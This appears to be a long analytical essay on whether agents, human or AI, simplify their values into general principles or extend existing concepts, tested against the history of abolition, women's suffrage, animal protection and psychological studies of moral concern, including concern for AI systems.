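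Asking other people would help less, because their verdicts might show what is right without showing what she values. Justice Everywhere's *An ad-hominem attack on anti-consequentialism* also argues that the people who write about their moral intuitions are unrepresentative, and that academic publishing favours complicated theories. If so, published intuitions could make morality look more complicated than it is.

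### Exceptions that aren't mistakes

When we fit a curve to measurements, we have no reason to care about the errors for their own sake, but the nurse may care deeply about a judgment that doesn't fit her principle. Suppose she thinks she should stay for an hour after work with an old man who taught her to read, even though other patients are lonelier. If someone points out that this is an exception to her usual pattern, she might agree and stay with him anyway. But if she learned that she had reached some harsh verdict, which also broke the pattern, only because she was exhausted, she would probably be happy to give it up.

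*Against being fanatical* argues that we can deliberately make exceptions when a case is important enough. For example, we might generally maximize expected value but refuse to hand our wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward for it, although even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth could make the trade seem like a good deal.

The nurse can do the same by accepting the welfare principle and adding the six judgments it would overturn as exceptions. If each exception takes ten words, the principle and its exceptions total 80 words, and she doesn't have to overturn anything. This total is lower than that of either the three principles or the twenty rules, whatever c is, and lower than that of the welfare principle alone if c is above 10. The earlier thresholds of 17.5 and 55 both hold only if writing an exception takes more than 55 words.

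A computer can compress a text file without losing anything, because it also stores whatever the patterns in the text don't cover, whereas a compressed photograph usually loses some detail. If the nurse compresses her judgments the way a computer compresses text, she gets a principle with some exceptions and keeps every verdict. She has a reason to overturn a judgment only if she thinks it was a mistake, or if she cares about it less than she cares about leaving out a ten-word exception. So a fairly mild preference for simplicity would give her a new general value without making her give up the old verdicts.

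Exceptions are also the easiest way to overfit, since enough of them can account for any set of judgments. Kant's neighbours could have defended the clause about husbands as something they cared about. The nurse can ask whether she would want an exception to apply to new cases. If she would also stay late for another old teacher, or for the neighbour who taught her to swim, she probably cares about gratitude. If she can't think of another case where it should apply, she may still care about this one man, but she has more reason to suspect overfitting.

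### Whether values come in pieces

The example also assumes that the nurse has separate values that she can count and replace. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay about what it would take to specify the values of a highly capable AI, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that human values aren't like this. He thinks a human value consists of many parts of the mind working together, without clear boundaries, rather than a single concept or plan.

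His main example is friendship. You notice a friend in the street more readily than you would an acquaintance, and this can revive a fading friendship. You also have habits and skills that work best when the friend is there, so using them makes you want the friend's company. If someone deleted all your knowledge of the friend and left only a feeling of warmth, it might soon fade, because nothing would draw you back into the things you used to do together.

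If this is right, the nurse can't replace her value of visiting sick friends with a principle about welfare as easily as she could replace a sentence in a rule book. The old value might still be there, as one of Ngo's commenters said of people who follow a stated principle. In the invented figures, she would have 20 words of principle on top of 200 words of rules. Benson-Tilsen says something similar about abstract ideas in general. Maxwell's equations gave physicists a unified account of Faraday's experiments on electricity and magnetism, but a physicist still needs to know the details of a particular experiment to say anything about it.

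A short principle could still summarize the nurse's judgments well, just as the ideal gas law summarizes what enormous numbers of molecules do. Benson-Tilsen's argument is more of a problem for the next step, in which the nurse comes to want what the principle describes for its own sake and stops wanting what she wanted before. It might take years of acting on the principle to change all the habits that make up her friendships, and some of those habits might never change.

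Benson-Tilsen thinks this may be partly temporary even in humans. Someone could write down, in a place she trusts, that a certain person is a good friend, and the note might be enough to preserve the value without all the habits. He also leaves open whether a mind with a cleaner design would keep its values separate from its other parts. If it did, replacing twenty rules with one principle could be about as easy as the example makes it look.

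## Whether the preference for simple principles is itself only one value among others

Even if an agent could easily replace its values with a single principle, it might have no reason to. Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who argued with Ngo about the gear, made this his main objection to value systematization. He had once held a view almost identical to Ngo's, but gave it up because he couldn't see why an urge to systematize would be strong enough to override the values it was supposed to simplify.

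### Why care about the summary?

Suppose an agent values three things, X, Y and Z, and notices that a simpler value, W, sums them up. Spelled out, Ruthenis's argument against switching to W goes something like this:

1. An agent judges a change to its values by the values it already has.
2. An agent that values X, Y and Z can use W as a shortcut when that saves effort, and go back to X, Y and Z when W would mislead it.
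3. So X, Y and Z give it no reason to want W for its own sake.
4. Only a further value, such as a liking for simplicity, could give it a reason, and this value would have to be stronger than the ones it pushes aside.

The nurse wants her patients to know the truth and her sick friends to have company. Caring about welfare instead won't get her more of either, and it may well get her less.

Ruthenis adds that the preference for simplicity would need to be stronger the further it moved the agent from its old values. Followed without limit, the preference also leads to an absurd result, because "the simplest values are no values". Hardly anyone wants to have no values, so people who prefer simplicity must prefer it only up to a point. How far they simplify then depends on their other preferences.

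The objection depends on the assumption that an agent judges changes to its values by the values it has now. That fits an agent that is thinking things over, but gradient descent can change a network's values without the network judging anything. So the objection applies to an AI that reasons its way to simpler values, but not obviously to one that gets them from training.

Keeping W as a shortcut is also harder than it sounds. If the nurse checks it against her four old values every time, she saves no effort, and if she never checks, she has effectively replaced them. She needs some sense of when "do what's best for people" will lead her wrong.

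Ruthenis once had an explanation for a strong urge to systematize. Early in training, a system might have many habits that each earn reward only in their own context. Once it learns to plan, it needs a goal, but it may have no concept of what the training rewards, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genetic fitness. Training might then give it an overriding drive to work out what its habits have in common and pursue that. Ruthenis still finds this plausible, but it is convoluted, and he thinks a simpler explanation is enough.

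### Translating values to a higher level

His simpler explanation is that agents think about the world at several levels of detail, from particular people up to groups and countries. When an agent often reasons at a high level, it translates its values into that level's terms and saves the result. High levels contain fewer things to care about, so several values can turn into one. "I like Alice" and "I like Bob" might both become "I like people", and near the top there may be only one value left, such as flourishing. Value concretization is the same process in reverse.

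The translated value is still only a means to Alice's and Bob's welfare, but people, unlike an ideal agent, can lose track of that. The more someone thinks about whole populations, the more she comes to care about them for their own sake, and he thinks people can go from following moral rules to being utilitarians in this way.

Suppose the nurse joins the committee that sets the hospital's visiting hours. Two of her friends are often on the wards, but on the committee it's quicker to think about "the patients". Ten years later, she votes for a rule that suits most patients but keeps her from seeing her friends, and it doesn't occur to her to mind. If she has only forgotten why she cared about the patients, a reminder should bring back her concern for her friends. If she hears the reminder and still can't see why her friends should count for more than anyone else, her values have changed,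 even if forgetting caused the change.

Means can become ends in themselves. Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* lists several forms a concern with healthy eating can take. People may count calories and nutrients, go by whether they feel hungry, believe that some foods are inherently healthy, or insist on organic food even when it has no measurable benefit. Similarly, punishing people who break norms makes sense as a strategy for maintaining cooperation, but nobody expects children to work through the game theory. They rely instead on the idea that people who do bad things deserve to suffer.

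But a value that forms like this needn't be simple or broad. Someone who eats only organic food has a fussier value than someone who wants to be healthy. Similarly, Ngo replies to Ruthenis that strategies an agent saves and forgets to update can be much more complicated than the original values and apply in far fewer situations. He therefore treats forgetting and systematizing as separate processes that sometimes look alike. Ruthenis agrees about strategies in general, but expects the ones agents save at higher levels to almost always be simpler.

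### Ngo's two replies

Ngo first replies that most agents strongly value simplicity. This reply accepts Ruthenis's description of simplicity as a value and disputes only its strength. Ruthenis doubts that it is especially strong even in people. Someone may leave a temperamental partner for one who is easier to get along with, but he thinks most changes in what people care about aren't like that. Ngo's own remark about food supports Ruthenis. A person who likes forty dishes feels no pressure to like only one, which would be odd if people had a strong general preference for simple values.

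His other reply is that agents with incomplete world-models want values that give answers in a wide range of situations. He also expects capable minds to be able to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about ethics and AI online, asked what "don't make sense" meant here, and why an unresolved conflict between values was a problem. People often go with whichever value feels stronger at the time.

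Dai's alternative gives the nurse an answer whenever one feeling is stronger, and she gives up nothing by adopting it. Like extending a concept or writing in an exception, it covers more cases without reducing the number of her values.

A nurse who goes by her feelings might want guidance that works beyond the case in front of her. If a colleague is going to cover her shifts, "do whatever I would feel like doing" isn't a useful instruction. Her feelings may also depend on how someone describes the case. Zhao mentions that people tend to think a policy is safe when they hear that it has a 90% chance of success, and risky when they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure. The nurse could therefore recommend a treatment and later the same day advise against it because someone described it differently.

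Both problems call for settled rules, but not for a single value. The nurse could rank truthfulness to patients first, then colleagues' secrets, then visits to friends, then beggars. She could write this ranking down for her colleague, and it would give the same answer however anyone described the case. The ranking might be a bad one, but it would settle every conflict between the four values, and she would still hold each of them for its own sake.

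Ngo may have been moving towards a similar view. When a reader pointed out that general relativity isn't really simpler than Newtonian mechanics, he answered that it is simpler than Newtonian mechanics plus special adjustments for Mercury's orbit. He then said he was considering whether agents really want "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises. Well-foundedness fits the argument about coverage better than simplicity does, but four ranked values are also a small set of premises.

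### Why people simplify anyway

People accept moral theories that conflict with some of their existing values, and Ruthenis's argument makes this puzzling. Dai had asked about it in 2011, and suggested that people apply a general rule of thumb that if many related intuitions fit a pattern and a few don't, the few are probably mistakes. The rule works well for shapes. If someone's guesses about which of two figures is bigger nearly always match the figures' areas, they should trust the areas when the two disagree. When people apply the same rule to morality, they may discard intuitions that weren't mistakes.

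Dai thought this could also explain why thoughtful people end up with opposite theories. Perhaps a person accepts the first theory that fits her intuitions well enough, and accepting it weakens the intuitions that don't fit. Two people could then start with the same intuitions, and one could become a utilitarian and the other an egoist because they read different books first. He found it suspicious that one rule of thumb could lead to such different conclusions, and suggested not doing anything irreversible until we understand why.

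Some readers doubted that people change this much. One thought that we keep our complicated motives but profess simple theories because those theories make it easier to win arguments and allies. Dai replied that people don't fully follow their theories, but their intuitions and actions do shift.

In 2023, under Ngo's post, Dai suggested four more explanations:

- People want to reason explicitly about their values, so they have to put them into words or symbols, and human reasoning can handle only so much complexity.
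- Moral philosophers compete for status, and their peers score a theory by how simple it is and how many intuitions it fits.
- People want to show their neighbours that they have locally approved values, which is easier if the values are easy to understand.
- People carry a taste for simplicity over from beliefs, where it works very well, to values, where it may not.

None of these is a reason to think the nurse's values would be better if they were simpler. The need to reason explicitly comes closest, but it only explains why she would want a short summary to think with, and Ruthenis doesn't object to her using one.

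### Without a moral truth to find

Some people simplify their values because they think morality itself is simple. One of Dai's readers said he used to believe in a simple morality because complex values seemed arbitrary, whereas a simple value could be part of the structure of the universe. If he had been right, his preference for simplicity would have been a way of finding the truth, and he wouldn't have needed to weigh it against his other values.

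Zhao's own case for simple theories assumes there are moral truths. Zhao also looks at three other reasons philosophers might have for overturning many of their judgments in favor of a simple, consistent and deep theory.

Convenience isn't enough to justify a preference for simple principles, because people make most everyday moral judgments without effort. Applying a simple theory can be harder than making those judgments, and utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have advised against calculating the consequences of each act.

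The philosopher Shelly Kagan might offer a moral reason to prefer simple principles. He argues that we should reject any moral distinction that we can't explain by a more general one. We should clearly reject the slaveholder's distinction by skin color. But Zhao points out that most of us keep other unexplained distinctions, such as the one between friends and strangers, even after reflecting on them. Explanations also have to end somewhere, so Kagan must accept at least one unexplained distinction. To argue that having one is better than having five, he would already need to value simplicity.

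The remaining possibility is that the preference for simple principles is a personal taste. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was not a moral realist, said he wanted general principles out of a wish "to be whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao objects that we use moral judgments to tell other people what to do. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, one member shouldn't insist on a film, and it would be no better to condemn people because of a taste for simplicity that they don't share.

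This objection is about judging others, so it gives Bennett no reason to stop arranging his own values as he likes. His wish to be whole is the kind of value Ruthenis says an agent would need. Zhao thinks that someone with no moral truth to find would still have reasons to tidy up some of her judgments, for instance those that rest on a distinction she rejects on reflection. He compares this to straightening an intersection rather than demolishing whole neighbourhoods to fit a grid.

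### Carlsmith on consistency and self-knowledge

Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, also doubts that a bare preference for orderly values should count for much against suffering, death or joy, but he makes an exception for logical consistency. Someone might say that we must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child nearby, that we may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. No policy can fit all three claims, whatever that person prefers. Logic therefore gives them a reason to revise their views that doesn't depend on their tastes. It doesn't settle which claim to drop, however, and they might end up with a longer list of rules because they decide that distance matters after all.

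Most of what people call coherence is weaker than logical consistency. Carlsmith gives an example from population ethics, with invented numbers. In world A, ten people each have a welfare of 100. World A+ raises them all to 101 and adds a million lizards with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. World Z has as many beings as A+, all with a welfare of 2. A+ seems better than A, since it helps everyone in A and adds lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has more welfare and spreads it equally. Yet many people would much rather have A than Z. Their preferences are circular, but an agent can actually have circular preferences, whereas it can't carry out a contradiction.

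The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z would pay a dollar to swap A for A+, another to swap A+ for Z, and a third to get back to A. She would have lost three dollars and gained nothing. This seems to give any agent with a use for money a reason to become more coherent, whether or not it likes order.

Carlsmith finds the argument less convincing than he used to. Such sequences of trades seem rare in real life, and someone who sees one coming can pick a world and stick with it. To escape the circle, she has to act against one of her three preferences, and she may care about all of them more than she cares about a few dollars. If she only wants more money or influence, practicing public speaking might help her more than making her preferences consistent.

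The money pump argument also gives an agent no reason to have fewer values. If the nurse gives each of her four values a fixed weight and always chooses the option with the highest total, nobody can lead her through a cycle of trades that leaves her worse off. An agent with a thousand values could do the same. So even a successful argument for coherence would only give an agent reason to settle how its values trade off.

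In a second essay, Carlsmith gives his own reason for examining one's values even without believing in moral truths. He wants to know what he is doing with his life and to choose it. People who call their values "a mess" avoid some awful conclusions, but they lose some self-knowledge, whereas a utilitarian can at least say what he is a force for.

This is a reason to want a short description of one's values, but the description also has to be true. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who writes a fine document about treating all men as equals while owning slaves, so his account of himself is brief but false. Carlsmith warns against simplifying yourself to become easier to see, and says that the examined life competes with other values, such as jogging, rather than overriding them. He values it highly, but that is still different from Ngo's claim about most agents.

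### Who has the habit

If simplicity is one value among others, some people should care about it much more than others do. Haidt found something like this in his doctoral research. He interviewed 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States, in twelve groups from richer and poorer backgrounds. He described acts that broke a taboo but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog, a woman using her country's flag as a rag, and a man having sex with a dead chicken before eating it. He asked whether each act was wrong, and why.

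Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, tolerated the man with the chicken. They were as likely as anyone else to say that watching such an act would bother them, but they often set the feeling aside because nobody was harmed. Haidt also interviewed working-class adults outside a McDonald's a few blocks away. When he asked them why an act was wrong, many paused for a long time or stared at him in disbelief.

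With about thirty people per group, the exact percentage doesn't mean much, and the results are only indirect evidence about systematizing. Some people who condemned the acts may have thought that someone was harmed, despite what the story said. The students may also have learned the harm principle from others rather than reached it by compressing their own intuitions. But they do seem to be using a principle to overrule reactions they still have, and the habit of applying it seems to depend on education.

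Haidt connects this with a 2010 review of dozens of studies, in which the psychologists Joe Henrich, Steve Heine and Ara Norenzayan concluded that people from Western, educated, rich democracies are psychological outliers. Haidt thinks these people tend to sort things into categories and reason from those, while most people pay more attention to relationships. He contrasts the rule-based theories of Kant and Mill with the *Analects* of Confucius, a collection of sayings about particular duties that don't reduce to a single rule.

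The writer David Chapman suggests one way the habit of systematizing might spread. In his view, people in traditional cultures don't justify their customs. When modern critics ask why they follow these customs, fundamentalists defend the tradition with a system of reasons, which makes the tradition modern. If he is right, people start to systematize partly because others keep asking them to explain themselves.

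### An AI's taste for simplicity

An AI would get its preference for simplicity from training. Where training simplifies the AI's values directly, Ruthenis's objection offers no protection, but the AI avoids losing reward only if the simpler value leads to the same rewarded behavior. An AI that values honesty only as a means to welfare will sometimes tell a kind lie, so it will get less reward if developers include such cases in training and penalize the lies. To do this, developers would have to think of the cases in which the original values and the simpler one lead to different behavior.

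Alternatively, the AI might learn a habit of simplifying and apply it when it reflects. Dai wasn't sure how his explanations applied to AI, and some seem to apply poorly. An AI may be able to reason explicitly with thousands of rules at once, so it needs a short list less than a person does. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that societies want simple moral rules because people have to remember them and use them to settle disputes. The need to remember rules wouldn't matter much to an AI with a good memory either.

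Carrying a preference for simplicity over from beliefs to values is more worrying. Developers want AIs to find short, general solutions in mathematics and programming, and an AI that learned to prefer them there might prefer them in ethics too. People also often ask AI assistants to explain themselves. If Chapman is right about traditions, these requests could encourage an assistant to invent a system behind values it originally learned one at a time.

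If an AI prefers simple principles, it can still ask how much weight to give that preference, as a person can. It might decide that it cares more about honesty than about having a tidy set of values. Zhao's example of the park and the film gives a further reason for restraint, because a powerful AI that simplified its values would be acting on its own preference to everyone else's detriment.

Forgetting could change an AI's values even if it had no preference for simplicity. Suppose an AI values honesty and kindness and often uses "welfare" as a shortcut for both. If developers then trained it on its own answers, the answers would carry over into the next version more reliably than the reasons behind them. After several rounds, the AI might care about welfare directly, much as the nurse did after ten years on the committee. This is speculative, but developers could guard against it by recording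 the original values and testing whether reminding the AI of them still changes what it does.

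## The widening of moral concern as a test of both accounts

Ngo and Armstrong both use the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts, as an example. *Value systematization* lists it as a case of systematizing, and Ngo adds that extending concern from our own welfare to other people's is in some sense the whole foundation of morality. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong starts with "all men are created equal" from the American Declaration of Independence. Many of its signers owned slaves, and they had no intention of letting women vote. Armstrong admits the contradiction but sees a "relatively straight line" from those words to votes for women, which he counts as a successful extrapolation.

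### What each account predicts

Suppose the nurse adopts the principle that suffering counts. The principle immediately covers the flood victim, the mice in the hospital's laboratory and the hens that lay the canteen's eggs. Her concern should spread quickly to any being she thinks can suffer, however little it resembles anyone she cared about before. She should also lose her concern for whatever can't suffer. She might still tidy her grandmother's grave to please her mother, but no longer for her grandmother's sake.

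If she extends a concept instead, she starts from the beings she already cares about and asks which others are enough like them. She will probably reach dogs, then hens, then crabs, and she might stop anywhere along the way. She still puts her friends ahead of strangers and tidies the grave.

History is a messier test than this. She has a reason to neglect the grave only if she believes that nothing except suffering counts, not merely that suffering counts. Ngo thinks the wider circle fits fairly well with conservatism, so he could expect some old concerns to survive. Slow change in a whole society doesn't prove much either, because thousands of people may each change their minds quickly but in different decades, while those who profit from the old arrangement delay changes to the law. The arguments particular people made, and how far they took them, are more useful evidence.

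### Abolition

In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion for the British campaign against the slave trade. It showed a kneeling man in chains, with the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" Wedgwood was appealing to people who already thought men and brothers deserved better, and he wanted them to notice that the words applied to slaves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, made a similar argument in an 1852 speech. He refused to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders had conceded it in their own laws. Virginia, he said, had seventy-two crimes for which a black man could be put to death, only two of which carried the same penalty for a white man, and no state had such laws for cattle.

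Defenders of slavery contested the same words. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney granted that the Declaration's language would seem to include the whole human family, but ruled that its framers could not have meant people of African descent. He relied on whom the first users of "man" had in mind, whereas Douglass relied on what the word meant. On Armstrong's account we should expect disputes like this, though the account doesn't predict who will win them.

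A few abolitionists behaved much more like people with a new principle. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, denounced slaveholding to other Quakers until they disowned him. He also gave up meat, and he made his own clothes to avoid wearing anything produced by killing animals or by slave labour. But most abolitionists didn't go nearly so far. When the World Anti-Slavery Convention met in London in 1840, the men voted to exclude the women delegates from the proceedings.

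The law also changed in steps. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but did not pass an act to abolish slavery itself until 1833. The 1833 Act excluded the East India Company's territories and made most of the people it freed keep working for their former owners as "apprentices". It also gave the owners £20 million in compensation.

These steps are poor evidence for concept extension, because they look like the results of bargaining. Historians disagree about why Parliament acted. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had lost much of their value to Britain. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that they were still profitable when Parliament banned the trade. A large slave uprising had also taken place in Jamaica less than two years before the 1833 Act. The campaigners' arguments are evidence of how they reasoned, or at least of what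 they expected to persuade people, but not of why a majority voted as it did.

### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is an awkward test of the principle about suffering, which does little to settle who should vote. Hardly anyone had thought that women's pain didn't matter. The relevant principle would be something like equal political rights for every adult.

Some of the American women who went to London in 1840 helped to organize a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. Its Declaration of Sentiments copied the Declaration of Independence and changed one sentence to read "all men and women are created equal". Armstrong draws almost exactly this line, although the need to add "and women" suggests that "men" hadn't covered women before.

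Much of the later argument was about whether women already fitted a category that the law accepted:

- In 1867 John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights. He lost by 196 votes to 73.
- In 1868 more than five thousand women in Manchester claimed the vote under the new law anyway. An Act of 1850 provided that masculine words in statutes included women unless the statute stated otherwise. The judges rejected the claim.
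- In 1875 the United States Supreme Court agreed that women were citizens but ruled that citizenship did not include a right to vote.
- In 1928 Canada's Supreme Court decided that women were not "persons" who could sit in the Senate, because nobody would have read the word that way in 1867. A year later the Privy Council in London, which then had the final word, overruled it.

The Canadian case is a very pure example of concept extrapolation, in which one court went by the word's old uses and the other by its meaning. But lawyers have to argue from categories the law already contains, whatever convinced them personally. Mill, for example, was a utilitarian and argued from a general principle of equality between the sexes in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), but in Parliament he asked for "man" to be changed to "person".

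Suffragists' public arguments weren't always about justice either. The historian Aileen Kraditor found that American suffragists around 1900 relied increasingly on what women's votes would achieve, such as cleaner cities. Some white suffragists argued that white women's votes would offset those of black people and immigrants. No one who had reorganized her politics around equal rights could have sincerely argued this. These women had come to believe that the right to vote extended to people like themselves, but they kept the old distinction of race.

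British politicians often credited women's work during the First World War when they gave some women the vote in 1918. But the law covered only women over thirty who met a property qualification, or whose husbands did, and many munitions workers were younger. The age limit also prevented women from becoming a majority of the electorate. Women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

### Animals

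The clearest case of a principle widening moral concern is a footnote that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, published in 1789. He argued that reason and speech couldn't decide whether a being's interests count, since a grown horse has more of both than a week-old baby. He concluded that the question was "Can they suffer?" This extended moral concern to every animal that can, and he compared their situation to that of slaves. Yet in the same footnote he approved of killing animals for food, on the grounds that they don't dread death in advance and that a butcher can kill them faster than nature would.

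Bentham also acted as the principle predicts when most people would not, since a corpse has no claim to an undisturbed burial if only feelings matter. He left his body for dissection, which many people then dreaded, and asked his friends to put his dressed skeleton on display. It is still at University College London.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer turned Bentham's question into a case against most farming. He argued that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, whatever species has them, and that a stone has no interests because it can't suffer. He still had to judge how far to extend the concept of suffering, and in the first edition he drew the line somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster.

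British animal protection law began with the animals people worked with and ate. An Act of 1822 protected horses, cattle and sheep from cruelty, and one of 1835 added dogs and banned animal fights. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates, and also octopuses, crabs and their relatives, which were added after a government-commissioned review found good evidence that they can feel. Crabs are too unlike horses for resemblance to explain their inclusion. The protection they gained is modest, though. The Act sets up a committee to report on whether ministers have considered animals' welfare, but it doesn't itself ban boiling lobsters alive.

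Campaigners for apes and elephants have taken the opposite approach in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked judges to treat particular animals as legal persons with a right to liberty. It relied on evidence that chimpanzees and elephants are self-aware and make choices, and so resemble the persons the law already recognizes. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to do this for a chimpanzee called Tommy, reasoning that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. In 2022 New York's highest court refused by five votes to two for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. A dissenting judge pointed out that courts had once used the same legal procedure to free enslaved people. In Argentina, a judge accepted a similar argument in 2016 and sent a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary.

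Steven Wise, the lawyer who founded the Project, had taken up animal law after reading *Animal Liberation*. Singer's principle in that book covers hens, but Wise's legal argument leaves them out. His court papers are better evidence of what he thought judges would accept than of how his own concern had spread.

### Measuring people's moral circles

Psychologists have tried to measure the moral circle directly. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked people to place thirty beings and things in one of four zones, from an inner circle of the highest concern (3 points) to a region outside all moral concern (0). There were three in each of ten groups, so a group could score up to 9. These are the averages for 117 Americans in their first study:

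| Group | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | A close friend | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | A co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | A charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | A refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | A foreign citizen | 4.52 |
| "High-sentience" animals | A chimpanzee, a cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | A coral reef, an old forest | 3.53 |
| "Low-sentience" animals | A chicken, a fish | 2.64 |
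| Plants | An apple tree | 2.52 |
| Villains | A murderer | 1.10 |

This is roughly what concept extension predicts. Concern falls off with distance, and the old distinctions remain. The reef outranks the chicken and the apple tree outranks the murderer, whereas a principle about suffering would put the reef last and rank the murderer with other people. Such a principle would also cover both outgroups and animals, but concern for outgroups correlated only weakly (0.26) with concern for chickens, fish and bees.

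The scale is a hard test for the principle, however, because its inner zones covered personal responsibility as well as concern. Someone could think that a murderer's pain matters without feeling responsible for him. The averages also come from a single point in time, and Crimston et al. caution that people need not all widen their concern in the same order.

Another of the studies asked 91 people how much fear and pain each of the thirty could feel. People who saw more capacity for feeling tended to have wider circles, but the correlation was only 0.30. Wider circles do seem to affect how people act. In the last study, researchers invited 89 students to write in support of legal personhood for Tommy the chimpanzee. The odds of writing were about 6% higher for each extra point on the 90-point scale.

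Later studies support the same conclusion. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reports new ratings on the full scale, in which reefs, forests and parks scored slightly higher than dolphins, chimpanzees and cows. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports much the same order, from family to evildoers, in a Chinese sample. Participants who identified more strongly with humanity as a whole cared more about strangers and others at the edges of moral concern, and no less about their families.

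People don't seem to withdraw concern from sacred places either. In the first study in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* (Bastian, Crimston and colleagues, 2023), 98 participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, including a culturally sacred plot of land and a plot for building, and an antique table and a new one. The average rating was 5.79 out of 7 for the sacred, old or rare things and 3.64 for their ordinary counterparts. Participants rated the first group as slightly more able to feel pain, but a clear gap remained after the researchers allowed for that. Participants had just read a definition of intrinsic value, which may have encouraged them to apply it.

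The best psychological evidence for a principle comes from judgments about torture. In one experiment in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, people rated the minds of seven creatures and compared how wrong it was to harm them. They thought a person could experience the most, followed by an orangutan, a dog, a cow, an octopus, a pigeon and an ant, and they condemned torture in the same order. Likeness to humans would also explain most of this order, but not why people thought it worse to torture an octopus than a pigeon, since the octopus is a far more distant relative of ours and looks much stranger.

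### Concern for AI systems

AI systems provide a newer test, because people have no long-standing customs for treating them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that subjective experience is one of the criteria academics most often suggest for giving an AI moral consideration. The public's judgments only partly follow that criterion.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 American adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things on a 100-point scale, judging how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much moral concern it deserved. An adult human averaged 95 and a rock 12. The AIs ranged from 18 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 36 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, and all of them scored below an ant and a river.

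Among the AIs, perceived capacity for pain and pleasure predicted moral concern more than twice as strongly as perceived ability to plan and control oneself. That fits a principle about suffering. But people gave more concern to a self-driving Tesla than to Replika, a companion chatbot, although they thought Replika could feel slightly more. Perhaps they were thinking of the car's owner, or were more concerned about an AI with a body.

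An earlier experiment by Ladak and others, described in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), suggests that having a body does increase concern for an AI. Among 1,163 participants, the features that drove concern were a physical body, helpful behaviour, autonomous decisions and emotional expression. *Alignment Is Not Enough* takes this to show that people base their concern on relationships and behaviour rather than verified consciousness. But emotional expression fits either view, because someone who cares only about suffering would also look for signs of suffering.

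Researchers have also tried changing what people believe about an AI's feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people read about Corion, a fictional assistant. Half read that it had moods and enjoyed a cool breeze, and the rest read that it felt nothing. The first description raised ratings of Corion's sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100, but it raised moral concern for AIs by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on each of two measures, and one of those increases just missed statistical significance. In a companion experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised concern slightly more, although sentience had the larger effect across all four experiments.

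This seems to count against the idea that people apply a principle about suffering, but the questions about moral concern covered robots and AIs in general. A reader could consistently decide that Corion matters and that other AIs feel nothing and so don't matter. A better test would ask readers how people should treat Corion.

### What people say and what moves them

People may not know why their concern extends as far as it does. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that many participants who were reluctant to harm an AI said that doing so was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. These answers are hardly reasons, and they don't mention the AI's feelings.

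People's beliefs about suffering can also depend on what they want to do. Crimston and colleagues cite research in which meat-eaters attributed less moral value to a cow when they were about to eat beef. Someone who accepts that suffering counts can therefore avoid acting on that principle by doubting that the cow suffers much, just as slaveholders avoided acting on "all men" by denying that the words covered everyone. Neither a principle nor a concept extends very far if people adjust their beliefs about the facts to fit what they want.

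Some influences on moral concern involve no argument. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* proposes that awe widens moral concern by changing how people experience themselves. If so, someone awed by a mountain landscape might start to care more about forests and foreigners, and only later find a principle or a resemblance to explain the change. Neither Ngo's account nor Armstrong's would describe how that person's values changed.

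### Has the circle also narrowed?

*Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, states the usual view that modern people extend concern to beings their ancestors would never have considered. Gwern Branwen disputes this in *The Narrowing Circle*. He points out that many past societies had obligations to gods, dead ancestors and sacred animals that most Westerners now ignore, and that in some countries the unborn have lost legal protections they once had. The circle of concern will seem to grow if we count only the beings added to it and not those removed.

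The standard reply is that people changed their beliefs about the world and kept their values. A Roman who brought food to his father's tomb thought his father would benefit. His descendants also care about their fathers, but they don't think the dead benefit from food. When the missionary Boniface cut down an oak sacred to a thunder god in the eighth century, he wanted to show the local people that no god would defend it.

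Branwen answers that this reply assumes the modern view of who exists. It also proves too much, because if better information explains why gods left the circle, it may explain why octopuses entered, and then we learn little about values from either change. The reply is also weaker for the unborn, because supporters and opponents of legal abortion can agree on every fact about a fetus and still disagree about its moral standing, or about how to weigh it against the woman's interests.

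Stated reasons are unreliable here as well. In 1547 the English government closed the chantries, where priests said masses for the dead. It declared that such masses were superstitious, but it also gained the chantries' property by closing them.

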